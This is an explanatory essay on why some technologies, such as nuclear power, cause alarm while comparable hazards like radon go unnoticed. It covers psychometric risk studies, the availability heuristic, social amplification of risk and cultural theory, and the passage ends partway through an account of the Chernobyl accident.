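# Why some technologies cause great alarm while comparable risks go unnoticed

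## How people judge risk, and why their judgements differ from death counts

A central finding of research on risk perception, the psychology of how people judge dangers, is that the fear a technology arouses is a poor guide to the number of people it kills. Two radiation hazards illustrate this. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident shook the whole nuclear industry, but it killed nobody at the time, and Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, expected few if any later cancer deaths from it. Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps out of rock and soil, collects in houses and causes lung cancer. The US Environmental Protection Agency attributes about 21,000 US deaths a year to it, most of them among people who have smoked. Yet radon has never drawn more than a small fraction of the attention that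 the reactor did.

A hazard is anything that can cause harm, such as a reactor, a gas or a piece of software. Its expected harm is a forecast, calculated by multiplying the probability of each possible outcome by its severity and adding the results. Its realized harm is the deaths, injuries and losses it has caused up to a given date. Salience is the attention a hazard gets, which researchers measure through news coverage, surveys or political action. Alarm is salience combined with fear and demands for action.

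A hazard's expected and actual harm can differ for a long time. Suppose that hazard A kills 100 people every year. Hazard B has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 100,000, and otherwise kills no one. Both have an expected harm of 100 deaths a year. After fifty years A has killed 5,000 people, while B has most likely killed no one, since the chance of fifty years without an accident is 0.999 to the fiftieth power, or about 95%. Those fifty years are also only weak evidence that B is safe. Someone who began with even odds on whether B was as dangerous as described or harmless would still put the chance of danger at about 49%.

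Hazard B carries a tail risk, which is a small chance of a very large loss. A death count alone is not enough to tell whether people who fear B more than A are mistaken or have noticed something that has not yet had time to appear in the statistics.

### The rating studies

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr made the first attempt to measure what risks people accept, using historical data rather than asking them. He assumed that society had reached a roughly optimal balance of risk and benefit by trial and error, so the data would show which risks were acceptable. He concluded that the risk people accept grows with about the cube of the benefit, and that they tolerate about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities such as skiing than from involuntary hazards such as food preservatives that provide the same benefit.

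Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, psychologists in Oregon, distrusted Starr's assumption and asked people directly about risks and benefits. For *How safe is safe enough?* (1978), they recruited members of the Oregon League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and their husbands, and gave them a list of 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power, handguns, bicycles and food colouring. Some participants ranked the items by risk of dying and others by benefit to society. Both groups gave the lowest item a score of 10 and scored the rest relative to it, so a 20 meant twice as risky or twice as beneficial. Everyone then said whether the present risk of each item was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer the item would have to become.

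The last step produced the theory. Each person rated all 30 items on nine seven-point scales:

- whether people take on the risk voluntarily
- whether death comes at once or later
- how well the people exposed understand the risk
- how well science understands it
- how far personal skill can avert harm
- whether the risk is new or old
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers
- whether people can think about it calmly or feel dread in the gut
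- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

These scales overlap a good deal. People who call a risk voluntary also tend to call it controllable and well understood. Factor analysis, a statistical method, uses the correlations between the scales to find the weighted sum of scales that accounts for as much of the variation among the hazards as possible. It then finds a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much as possible of the remaining variation. In the 1978 data, the first sum accounted for 59% of the variation and the second for 21%, so the researchers could describe each hazard with two numbers instead of nine and plot it as a point on a two-dimensional map.

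Later studies with more hazards and 18 scales settled the meaning of the two axes, and *Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) brought them to a wide scientific readership. A hazard scores high on the dread factor when people see it as uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and involuntary, feel a gut dread of it, and think its risks and benefits are unfairly split. It scores high on the unknown factor when they see it as new, unobservable, delayed in its effects and poorly understood. Dread matters more for public opinion. The higher a hazard's dread score, the riskier lay people judge it and the more strictly they want government to regulate it.

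Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein reported in *Rating the Risks* (1979) that people rated nuclear power at or near the extreme on every undesirable trait. The same people rated X-rays as more voluntary, more familiar, less catastrophic and less dreadful. X-rays also involve radiation, so radiation itself cannot explain the fear of nuclear power.

### Experts, lay people and annual deaths

The Oregon group also collected ratings from college students, from the Active Club (an association of business and professional people) and from experts in risk. Some of the resulting ranks, out of 30, with 1 as the riskiest:

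| Hazard | League of Women Voters | Students | Active Club | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Smoking | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Police work | 8 | 8 | 7 | 17 |
| Surgery | 10 | 11 | 9 | 5 |
| Swimming | 19 | 30 | 17 | 10 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |

The researchers found technical estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the 30 items. The experts' risk ratings followed these estimates so closely that the researchers concluded that experts use "risk" to mean annual deaths. Lay people's ratings were only moderately related to the estimates. Ignorance of the death counts explains at most part of this, because lay people who were asked to estimate annual deaths gave figures similar to the technical ones. They were also considering other things when they rated risk.

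People's judgements of risk partly reflected the potential for disaster. The researchers asked participants how many times deadlier than average a disastrous year would be, and multiplied this by each person's estimate of deaths in an average year. For nuclear power, almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths in a disastrous year, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study, a US government assessment from 1975, had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with a chance of about 1 in 2,000,000 in any year with 100 reactors running. Prompt deaths exclude later deaths from cancer, so the comparison is a little unfair to the respondents. Disaster potential explained much or all of the gap between nuclear power's perceived risk and its annual deaths, but much less about the other items on the list, few of which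 have any potential for disaster.

Two further experiments may help explain why a reactor accident without deaths could matter so much. In the first, the Oregon researchers gave 21 women ten accident stories they had written. Some were routine, such as a bus that skids on ice and kills 27 people, and others were ominous, such as a partial core meltdown that kills one. Ratings of grief and suffering followed the number of dead. Ratings of worry, and of how much money society should spend on preventing a repeat, instead followed how much the accident revealed about future danger, known as its signal value. In the second experiment, 78 students judged, for each of 30 hazards, how far an accident with one or two deaths would serve as a warning. Their answers correlated 0.58 with the dread factor, 0.71 with the unknown factor and 0.92 with the two combined. The samples were small, but the result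 fits Three Mile Island well, because people took that accident as a sign that the operators did not fully understand their own technology.

### Examples that come easily to mind

Some of the gap between fear and death counts comes from error. The best-documented source of that error is the availability heuristic, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1973. With this heuristic, people judge how often something happens by how easily they can recall or imagine an instance. This usually works because common things are easier to recall, but it fails when an event is memorable for other reasons.

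*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a test in which participants learned that motor accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year, then estimated the deaths from 40 other causes. They got the broad order right, but overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. They thought accidents were as deadly as diseases, although diseases killed about 15 times as many people, and that homicide was about as deadly as stroke, although stroke killed about 11 times as many. They also greatly overestimated deaths from botulism and tornadoes. Their estimates correlated with the number of deaths reported in newspapers, at about 0.70. Newspaper coverage may have influenced the estimates, but editors may also print what readers already care about.

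The absolute numbers in such studies are not very reliable, because they depend on the figure people are given to start from. A second group, which was told that electrocution causes 1,000 deaths a year, gave lower estimates for most causes, in some cases by a factor of five. The mistakes people make in ranking the causes are a more reliable finding.

Availability can also make people too calm. The geographer Robert Kates found in 1962 that people living on flood plains treated the worst flood they remembered as the worst they needed to plan for. Sales of earthquake insurance jump after an earthquake and then fall as memories fade. In another experiment, researchers showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start and asked what share of failures each accounted for. When the researchers left out three of the six main branches, the share for "all other problems" should have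 risen from about 8% to about 47%, but it only doubled. Mechanics with about 15 years' experience did little better. For a tail risk, being too calm is the more worrying error, since the event may have no precedent to remember and may have a cause that no one has listed.

When an outcome stirs strong emotion, people attend to how bad it would be and hardly at all to how likely it is, even when they know the odds. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein named this probability neglect in a 2002 article. His evidence included an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001), who asked people how much they would pay, hypothetically, to avoid various mishaps. The median answer was $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20 and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. For an electric shock, the median was $7 at 1% and only $10 at 99%. Slovic and colleagues had noticed something similar in the nuclear debate.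 An engineer who lists every improbable way buried waste might leak, to show how improbable each one is, may leave the audience thinking that many things can go wrong.

People can ignore small probabilities as well as exaggerate them. A fatal car accident happened about once in 3.5 million trips, so wearing a seat belt on any one trip seemed pointless. Over 50 years and about 40,000 trips, the chance of death was about 1%, and people who considered this lifetime figure viewed seat belts more favourably.

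### How much the two factors explain

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg has been the most persistent critic of the two-factor model. *Factors in Risk Perception* (Sjöberg, 2000) estimates that the model explains only about 20% of the variance in raw data, meaning the differences among individual people's ratings. Studies in the Oregon tradition reported far higher figures because they averaged all participants' ratings before looking for patterns, which cancels out most of the disagreement between people. *A Discussion of the Limitations of the Psychometric and Cultural Theory Approaches* makes the criticism most bluntly, saying that the model's claim to explanatory power rests on a "statistical illusion".

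The Oregon group's own data show a drop of similar size. Across the 30 hazards, with ratings averaged over 95 people, dread correlated 0.68 with perceived risk. When Slovic and colleagues compared individuals' ratings of one hazard at a time, the mean correlation was 0.19, and the correlation for nuclear power was only slightly higher, at 0.24. On average, dread accounted for 46% of the variance in the averaged ratings but under 4% in the individual ones.

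But that comparison changes two things at once. It stops averaging, and it examines why people differ instead of why hazards differ. Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007), in *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*, separated the two changes in a survey in Santiago, Chile, and found that each lowered the explained variance by a similar amount. Marris, Langford and colleagues (1997), in *Exploring the "Psychometric Paradigm"*, analysed 131 Norwich residents individually and found that they disagreed about the traits of the same hazard, but that most of the traits were still linked to perceived risk.

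The criticism therefore applies most strongly to claims about individuals. The dread factor does little to explain why one neighbour fears a reactor and another does not. The model is better at explaining why the public as a whole fears reactors more than swimming pools, which is a question about averages, although averaging still makes the model seem to fit people's opinions more closely than it does.

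Sjöberg also thinks that the list of traits is incomplete. In his work, the sense that a technology tampers with nature matters a great deal, which might help explain why people judge a reactor differently from radon, which comes out of the ground naturally. Sjöberg (2006), in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, added that novelty matters little, and that experts judge risks much as the public does, except that they rate risks they are responsible for managing drastically lower. If he is right about experts, the ranks in the table above reflect professional role as well as knowledge.

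A replication supports the core of the model and one of his doubts. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the 1978 study almost unchanged with 75 American adults recruited online in 2013. The 30 perceived risks fell in much the same order as in the original study (rank correlation 0.83). The same two factors appeared, this time explaining 47% and 37% of the variation, and the dread factor now included lack of control and involuntariness. Handguns ranked first in perceived risk and nuclear power second. Nuclear power had fallen from an extreme position on the unknown factor to tenth of 30, but raters still gave it 5.97 out of 7 for catastrophic potential.

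The two factors together explained 60% of the variance in average perceived risk. Perceived risk was again higher for things that scored higher on dread, but it was lower for things that scored higher on the unknown factor. In 2013, the things people rated most dangerous included several whose dangers everybody understands, such as handguns and smoking. Neither study had enough participants for a precise comparison, and these results are again averages, but they count against the common idea that people simply fear whatever is new.

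### Error or reasonable concern

Researchers broadly agree that lay people and experts rank hazards differently, but disagree about how governments should respond. Paul Slovic argues that the public's idea of risk includes legitimate concerns that death counts omit, such as whether people chose a risk, whether they can control it, who bears it and who profits, and whether it could kill thousands at once. On this view, no definition of risk is neutral. Baruch Fischhoff, Stephen Watson and Chris Hope illustrated this by building a risk index for energy technologies from deaths among workers, deaths among the public, illness, dread and uncertainty. Which technology ranked riskiest depended on the weight they gave each part, and scientists have no special authority to set those weights.

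Slovic and his colleagues also argued that experts are subject to the biases they see in others. Seven internationally known engineers were each asked for a range with an even chance of containing the height at which an embankment's clay foundation would fail, and none of the ranges contained it. An official review concluded that the Reactor Safety Study had understated its error bands. The physicist John Holdren concluded more generally that, for tail risks, the chance of a serious mistake in the analysis can be much larger than the probability the analysis produces. For example, if a model puts the chance of an accident at one in a million, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model is badly wrong and the true figure is 1 in 100, the overall probability is about 11 in a million. Nearly all of that comes from the possibility of error.

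In *Risk and Reason* (2002) and *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein accepts that people may rationally care about more than the number of deaths, but he doubts that this explains most of the gap between public judgements and death counts. He treats availability and probability neglect as mistakes, and argues that a government that regulates in response to them will spend money on small dangers while neglecting larger ones. He also finds traits such as voluntariness less clear than they look, since whether a risk is voluntary often depends on how much people know about it and how difficult or expensive it would be to avoid. He wants regulators to correct the factual errors and then give weight to whatever values remain.

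The evidence supports each side on different points. People who think homicide kills as many people as stroke are wrong, whatever their values. But lay people's estimates of annual deaths were accurate enough that such errors cannot fully explain why their judgements of risk differ from death counts. The nuclear dispute was largely about the size and probability of the worst accident, and Holdren's argument applies fully there. It means that the public's disagreement with the official figure was not by itself proof of a mistake, though it does not justify believing just any large number.

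Sunstein's plan also depends on being able to separate facts from values. In a 2006 review of *Laws of Fear*, Dan Kahan, Slovic and two co-authors argued that people's cultural commitments shape what they believe the facts to be, so a regulator who tries to correct the public's errors will often overrule its values. Sunstein replied that it is an error to let values decide factual beliefs, and that governments should respond to people's values but not to their blunders.

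## How institutions and the media amplify or mute a risk

Most of the people who rated hazards for the Oregon studies had never lived through a reactor accident or caught botulism. They had heard about such things from newspapers, officials and friends, and their ratings could not show what happened to the information along the way. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), by the geographer Roger Kasperson, the sociologist Ortwin Renn, Slovic and five others, tries to describe that process and explain why some events that experts consider minor lead to great alarm and heavy economic losses, while some serious hazards arouse little interest.

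In social amplification, people, media and institutions strengthen the response to a hazard beyond what technical assessment would suggest. In attenuation, they weaken the response to a serious hazard. The metaphor comes from communications theory, in which a relay receives signals from a source, strengthens some, weakens or drops others, adds a few of its own and sends on a new message.

### A cheese recall, stage by stage

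One of the paper's examples is Vacherin Mont d'Or, a prized soft cheese made in Switzerland and France. In 1987 the Swiss authorities found bacteria in it, recalled it and ordered 200 tons incinerated. French producers at first celebrated their rivals' misfortune, but worldwide consumption of the cheese, from all producers, then fell by more than 25%.

The process starts with a risk event, any occurrence that makes a hazard visible, such as an accident, a leak or a report of illness. Here it was the discovery that the cheese carried *Listeria*, a bacterium especially dangerous to newborns and old people. Doctors in the canton of Vaud had seen unusual numbers of infections since 1983 without finding the cause. The Lausanne microbiologist Jacques Bille later counted 122 cases and 34 deaths between 1983 and 1987, figures that Kasperson and colleagues do not mention.

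News of the event then passes through "amplification stations", which include the scientists who assess the risk, the agencies that manage it, news media, campaign groups, opinion leaders and circles of friends. The Vacherin story went from laboratories to the Swiss government and on to the press, and the New York Times reported the quarrel between French and Swiss producers on New Year's Day 1988. Shoppers were stations too, since each decided what to believe and what to tell others.

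A station usually passes on more than a fact. A station reporting on a factory's emissions may give the measured amount, conclude that it endangers health, condemn it for exceeding the legal limit and attach an image such as "big business". Kasperson and colleagues suspected that adding or removing such symbols may be the single most powerful way to change a message.

Experts also filter information about risks. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency was dealing with ethylene dibromide, a fumigant for soil and grain. Because the public was worried about chemicals in food and groundwater, the agency concentrated on those two routes of exposure, although it knew that leaded petrol was also exposing many people through the air. Journalists and politicians therefore heard from the start about the cancer risks from food and water but not about exposure through the air.

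Kasperson and colleagues thought that four features of information about a risk could strengthen the public's response: its volume, how far people dispute it, how dramatic it is and what it symbolises. Heavy coverage can revive memories of earlier failures even when each story is balanced, and the physicist Alvin Weinberg remarked that it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them. Disputes between experts make the public doubt that anyone understands the hazard. At Three Mile Island, the drama came from a report that a hydrogen bubble might blow the top off the reactor within two days. Symbols differ between technologies, as nuclear energy makes people think of mushroom clouds and solar power makes them think of warmth. The Vacherin story combined dispute, drama and symbolism, with a public quarrel, a bonfire of cheese and a contaminated luxury.

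People use mental shortcuts, such as the availability heuristic, and their own values to decide which risks matter. They also take cues from the groups they belong to, and once a hazard becomes a political dispute, each side tends to hold its position despite new evidence.

The third pathway is signal value, or what people infer from an event or message. Kasperson and colleagues gave examples in which this differs greatly from what was said. If regulators resign in protest, the public may infer that the managers are hiding something. On this account, a true and reassuring statement can increase alarm. If regulators announce that a contaminant in the water poses a very low risk compared with other risks, the public may infer that the managers do not care about those who will be harmed.

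The last pathway is stigma, the lasting negative image of a place or product that leads people to avoid it. The best-known case is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built on buried chemical waste. The interest in stigma was partly practical, since some of the research funding came from Nevada's Nuclear Waste Project Office, a state agency opposing a federal plan to bury reactor waste in the state. Stigma also explains the French cheesemakers' losses better than the other pathways do, because the recall was Swiss but they sold their cheese under the same name.

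Their losses were a secondary effect. Kasperson and colleagues compared such effects to ripples from a stone dropped in a pond. The effects can reach the victims first, then the company or agency, then a whole industry and finally other technologies. They include lost sales, lawsuits, new regulation and damaged trust, and some change the physical danger. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted reactors more often for safety checks, although shutdown and startup are the riskiest phases of operation. Effects that spread from one technology to another are harder to document, but Cox and colleagues found one in British workshops on removing carbon dioxide from the air. Participants distrusted assurances about the new methods because they felt officials had also told them that fracking for gas was safe.

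### Attenuation

Kasperson and colleagues named four well-documented hazards that drew little public interest for the size of the risk: radon in houses, smoking, driving without a seat belt, and aflatoxin, a strong carcinogen that mould produces on peanuts and that can end up in peanut butter. Some attenuation, or muting, of risks is necessary, because nobody could get through a day while attending to every hazard. Attenuation becomes dangerous when it holds back measures that would save lives.

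The same stages help to explain why radon gets little attention, and why the response can stay weak without anyone suppressing information. The gas causes no accidents, and the lung cancers it causes look like any others, so the relays seldom have an event to report and have no dramatic images to show. Kasperson and colleagues thought that an event's wider effects often depend on whether people can assign blame, and nobody is to blame for a gas that comes out of the ground. Householders may also prefer not to measure it, since a high reading means expensive work.

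Direct experience mutes the risk of driving without a seat belt, because almost every journey ends safely. Smoking is a less clear example of a muted risk. The Oregon raters put it near the top of their lists, so they knew it was dangerous, but the political response stayed weak for decades. Attenuation can therefore affect what people know, how strongly they feel or what governments do, and a hazard may be muted in one of these respects but prominent in another.

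Smoking shows that dispute over a risk can reduce concern as well as raise it. From the 1950s, tobacco companies publicised doubts about the evidence of harm, which gave smokers a reason to carry on. Kasperson and colleagues expected dispute to increase concern when the public already feared the hazard. Doubt is more likely to reassure people who enjoy the hazard or profit from it.

*The social amplification of risk framework* (Kasperson, Webler and colleagues, 2022) describes a study by Cantor and colleagues of why the public response to the American opioid epidemic stayed muted until about 2011, even as the warning signs grew stronger. The muted response allowed the problem to become a national emergency. Cantor and colleagues found the framework useful for organising this history but thought it paid too little attention to economic incentives, which also mattered in the epidemic. Most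 research using the framework has examined amplification, although the 2022 review considers attenuation just as common.

### Messages passed from person to person

The 1988 paper presented its ideas as a proposal. Laboratory studies have since tested one part of it, the claim that each person who relays a message changes it. In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) tested this with discussions about triclosan, an antibacterial agent whose safety was disputed and about which their participants knew almost nothing. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six media articles about it, taken from the first page of a Google search. That person then discussed triclosan with a second, who discussed it with a third, and so on. The researchers ran 15 chains and analysed up to ten people in each.

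Most of the information was lost as it passed from person to person. In one typical chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 pieces of information, of which 13 reached the next conversation and three reached the end, all distorted. Participants also added seven new pieces along the way. The messages in different chains became less alike, with one chain ending up discussing breastfeeding and another Greenpeace protests. By the tenth position, on average, 87% of the information in one chain's message was missing from another's, compared with 53% at the start.

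Warnings lasted longer than reassurances. On the researchers' fitted curves, about 24% of the negative statements survived to the tenth person in the chain, compared with about 11% of the positive ones. People who considered triclosan more dangerous tended to pass on a more alarming message than they had received, though this link was weak (a correlation of 0.25). Listeners' judgements moved towards the tone of what they heard, by about 0.45 points for each extra point of difference between the message and their starting view. The researchers estimated that starting view by asking about chemicals in food and cosmetics, because people who had never heard of triclosan could not rate it.

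Moussaïd and colleagues then simulated longer chains, in which each person's opinion moved part of the way towards the message and each speaker randomly added or dropped statements in line with their own opinion. When everyone began with the same leaning, a neutral message soon came to match it, and its original content no longer mattered. Groups kept their initial leaning, so the same mechanism amplified the risk in worried groups and muted it in relaxed ones. In a neutral group, a neutral message could become alarming or reassuring by chance.

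Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, tested whether messages about a dreaded topic change faster than messages about a mild one as people pass them on. They had 154 people, mostly in their early twenties, pass written messages along 14 chains, seven about nuclear energy and seven about food additives. Each chain began with articles that balanced dangers and benefits. Of the statements that were either positive or negative, 74% were negative for nuclear energy and 65% for additives. Negativity rose significantly along the nuclear chains and not along the additive ones, but the two trends did not differ significantly when compared directly. People's perceived risk rose about equally for both topics.

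The experiment also tested a correction by splitting each chain in two at the sixth position. In one branch, the sixth person read the original balanced articles as well as the latest message. This made the next message more accurate, with 20% of its statements distorted, compared with 61% in the other branch. In the nuclear chains, however, negativity did not return to its starting level, and the re-informed writers' messages were not significantly less negative than the others'. With only seven nuclear chains, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. People who already knew more about the topic passed on less negative messages, so prior knowledge did appear to help.

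Outside the laboratory, people hear about risks from many sources and can reply to them. *Social amplification of risk* (2001), a study for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, examined newspaper and television coverage from the first half of 1999 and how people interpreted it. The study found that people also drew on personal experience and local knowledge, rather than passively absorbing what experts and journalists told them. Since the 1988 paper, social media have added software that promotes some messages and buries others. In their 2022 review, Kasperson and colleagues ask whether amplification by such software is still "social".

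### Cascades and limited attention

In a real community, unlike in the chain experiments, people hear what many others say. The economist Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein argued in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999) that this can make a belief spread simply because others seem to hold it. Suppose that ten neighbours each have a weak private impression of whether a waste dump is dangerous. The first two to speak are worried. The third has a reassuring impression but reasons that two impressions outweigh one, and says that he is worried too. The rest reason the same way, so all ten say they are worried, although only the first two relied on their own impressions.

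Kuran and Sunstein described an informational cascade, in which people believe a danger is serious because others seem to believe it, and a reputational one, in which people who doubt the danger keep quiet for fear of seeming callous or ignorant. Both make the hazard easier to call to mind, and so, through the availability heuristic, make it seem more likely. Campaigners who understand this, whom Kuran and Sunstein called availability entrepreneurs, can start a cascade by publicizing one well-chosen case. Their examples included Love Canal and Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples until a 1989 television report frightened buyers away. They accepted that such campaigns sometimes do good by drawing attention to a neglected problem. To limit the damage from the others, they proposed insulating civil servants better from sudden public demands and creating a publicly accessible database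 of scientific information on risks.

A cascade explains how one hazard gains attention but not what happens to the rest. *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988), by the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk, addresses that question. Newspapers have limited space, legislatures limited time and charities limited budgets, so each of these "public arenas" can carry only so many problems at once. The number of recognised problems therefore depends on the capacity of the arenas rather than on the number of harmful conditions. Dramatic or new problems compete better for places, which puts radon at a disadvantage because it is neither. People in each arena also follow the others, so a problem that succeeds in one tends to spread. A hazard can drop out of public discussion because the audience has tired of it, while the harm continues unchanged.

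Individuals may face a similar limit. Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer suggested in 1991 that people have a "finite pool of worry", so fearing one thing more leaves less worry for others. The psychologist Elke Weber later applied the idea to climate change, citing Argentine farmers who worried less about politics as they worried more about the climate.

The Covid-19 pandemic provided a much larger test. Darrick Evensen and colleagues (2021) surveyed more than 1,800 British residents in April 2019 and the same people again in June 2020, and found no general decline in concern about climate change. Matthew Sisco and colleagues (2023) found that as people paid more attention to the pandemic, they paid less to the climate. But those who became more worried about the pandemic did not become less worried about the climate, and if anything worried slightly more. Attention therefore seems more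 limited than worry, which fits the arenas model, since newspaper space and parliamentary time are finite.

### The cultural explanation

Unlike the accounts above, which trace what happens to news of a hazard, the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky started with the society. In *Risk and Culture* (1982) they argued that no community can fear everything, so each focuses on dangers that help it defend its way of life and blame the people it already distrusts. The Lele of what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo suffered from many tropical diseases, but their fears centred on lightning, barrenness and bronchitis, which they connected with moral wrongdoing.

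Douglas and Wildavsky argued that in the United States, people who value markets play down hazards that would justify regulation, while people who value hierarchy trust the authorities to manage them. Egalitarian groups have no formal authority to hold their members together, so they rely partly on pointing to an outside threat, such as industrial pollution. On this view, the growth of environmental alarm in the 1970s reflected the growth of such groups more than any increase in pollution.

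If people interpret information about a risk through their cultural values, the same message should alarm one group and reassure another, rather than affect everyone in the same way. Dan Kahan, Slovic and colleagues tested this idea in 2009 with nanotechnology, which few Americans then knew much about. Among people who received no information about it, worry differed little by cultural outlook. Among those who read a balanced account of its risks and benefits, people with egalitarian and communal values became more worried than people with hierarchical and individualist ones.

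Cultural theory is much weaker as a general account of who fears what. Sjöberg, the critic of the two-factor model, found that survey measures of cultural outlook explained at most about a tenth of the differences between people's ratings of risk. The theory also does little to explain why every cultural group has a muted response to hazards such as smoking and radon. Kasperson and colleagues hoped to include culture as one influence among several, but *Cultural Theory and Risk*, a review of the field, expresses doubt that such deeply different approaches can be reconciled.

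### Amplified compared with what?

Kasperson and colleagues wrote in 1988 that risk does not divide into "true" risk and socially "distorted" risk. But the word "amplification" implies an original signal to make louder. The sociologists Arie Rip and Steve Rayner raised this difficulty the same year, and Rip asked whether the framework described a miscalculation or expressed a value judgement. *It was like the Titanic* (2019), an essay from Scotland's James Hutton Institute, argues that researchers can count the tweets about a Zika outbreak, but the framework gives them no way to decide how many are too many. The essay adds that agreement often comes only afterwards, as it did when the Grenfell Tower fire in London convinced almost everyone that the risk had gone unnoticed.

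The Vacherin recall supports the critics. Kasperson and colleagues presented it as a case of amplification without reporting the number of victims. Since 34 people died, more than a quarter of the known cases, refusing to buy the cheese for a season looks fairly sensible. Whether it was also sensible to avoid the French cheese depends on how likely that cheese was to carry the same bacterium, which shoppers could not have known. The same fall in sales could be an overreaction or ordinary prudence, and describing how the news spread does not show which.

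"The Social Amplification of Risk" (1988) argues that technical estimates leave out real losses, such as lawsuits, damaged trust and the cost of stricter regulation, and that amplification can therefore correct an assessment that was too narrow. Such losses do matter to anyone planning for an accident, but the argument is circular when used to defend the public's reaction. If frightened shoppers ruin French cheesemakers, the ruin becomes part of the risk of contaminated cheese, and the fear helps to justify itself. Counting illness separately from the losses caused by the reaction avoids this problem.

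In 2022 Kasperson and colleagues replied that they had offered a framework for organising evidence and suggesting hypotheses, not a theory that could predict outcomes. This description is fair, but with it they concede a serious limitation, because a framework that doesn't assign weights to its parts can be made to fit almost any outcome after the event. Their review also credits Ram and Webler's study of disputes over American offshore wind farms with the first close examination of the four features of information, which the original paper had listed more than thirty years earlier.

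Others have redefined amplification. Busby and Duckett (2012), in *Social risk amplification as an attribution*, treat it as an accusation people make against others who respond differently to the same hazard. Busby and Onggo (2013), in *Managing the social amplification of risk*, simulated outbreaks of animal diseases that infect people. The processes of the 1988 framework polarised the simulated responses, and subjective judgements of this kind polarised them considerably further. In some versions, anxiety never subsided. Redefining amplification removes the contradiction, but if amplification and attenuation are only accusations, nobody can say that the public has neglected radon, only that some experts think so.

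A more modest repair is to state the benchmark. A response is amplified if it is stronger than responses to other hazards with similar expected harm, and attenuated if it is weaker. These labels describe a difference in treatment, which may or may not be justified, and are only as reliable as the estimate of harm. For radon, scientists can check that estimate against lung cancer rates among miners and people exposed at home. For the worst possible reactor accident, they have mostly relied on models, which are open to Holdren's objection. Claims that the public neglects a well-measured hazard are therefore usually better supported than claims that it exaggerates a tail risk.

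## Nuclear power and the coal it replaced

Nuclear reactors and coal plants both generate electricity, so researchers can compare the harm each has done per unit generated. Few pairs of hazards allow so direct a comparison. Epidemiologists have studied deaths from coal smoke for decades. Most deaths attributed to reactors come from three accidents, and much of that toll is an estimate that nobody can check against death records.

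### Three Mile Island, 1979

On 28 March 1979, at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the pumps feeding water to the second reactor's steam generators stopped. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open, so cooling water drained away. The operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, but the thick concrete containment building kept nearly all the radioactive material inside.

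The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, estimates that the two million people around the plant received on average about 1 millirem above their usual background dose. A chest X-ray gives about 6. Radiation scientists commonly assume about one fatal cancer for every 2 million millirem of combined dose. On that assumption, the accident will cause about one death among the two million people, several hundred thousand of whom will die of cancer anyway.

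The epidemiologist Steve Wing and colleagues argued in 1997 that lung cancer and leukaemia had risen more where the plume from Three Mile Island had passed, and that the releases must have been larger than officials believed. But the rise appeared within about six years, which is early for lung cancer caused by radiation. A University of Pittsburgh team that followed some 32,000 nearby residents to 1998 also found no consistent increase in cancer deaths.

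The response was far out of proportion to that dose. Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave, a group of a few thousand, but about 144,000 people left. A presidential commission blamed poor training, confusing control rooms and attitudes at the NRC, which then rewrote its rules. The industry set up an institute to inspect its own plants. For about three decades, American utilities ordered no reactors that were eventually completed. Orders had already dried up before the accident because construction costs were rising and electricity demand was growing more slowly, so the accident worsened an existing decline.

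### Chernobyl, 1986

On 26 April 1986 the crew of reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, ran a safety test at very low power with several safety systems switched off. In this reactor design, the reaction sped up when cooling water boiled, and the control rods briefly added power as they went in. When the crew pressed the emergency shutdown button, the power surged and explosions tore the building open. The reactor had no American-style containment shell, and it burned for about ten days.

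Two workers died in the first hours of the Chernobyl accident. Doctors diagnosed acute radiation sickness in 134 plant staff and emergency workers, of whom 28 died within months. The authorities took about 36 hours to evacuate the neighbouring town and told the wider public nothing until a Swedish plant had detected the fallout. Meanwhile, children drank milk containing radioactive iodine. By 2015 doctors had recorded about 20,000 thyroid cancers among people in the region who had been under 18 at the time. The United Nations committee on radiation, UNSCEAR, attributes about a quarter of them to the accident. Few of the patients have died of the disease, which usually responds to treatment.

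Estimates of the eventual deaths from Chernobyl range from a few thousand to nearly a hundred thousand. In 2005 a group of UN agencies projected up to 4,000 among the roughly 600,000 most exposed people. The World Health Organization reached about 9,000 by including several million others in Belarus, Russia and Ukraine. The epidemiologist Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues estimated 16,000 across Europe by 2065, with an uncertainty range of 6,700 to 38,000. Greenpeace estimated 93,000.

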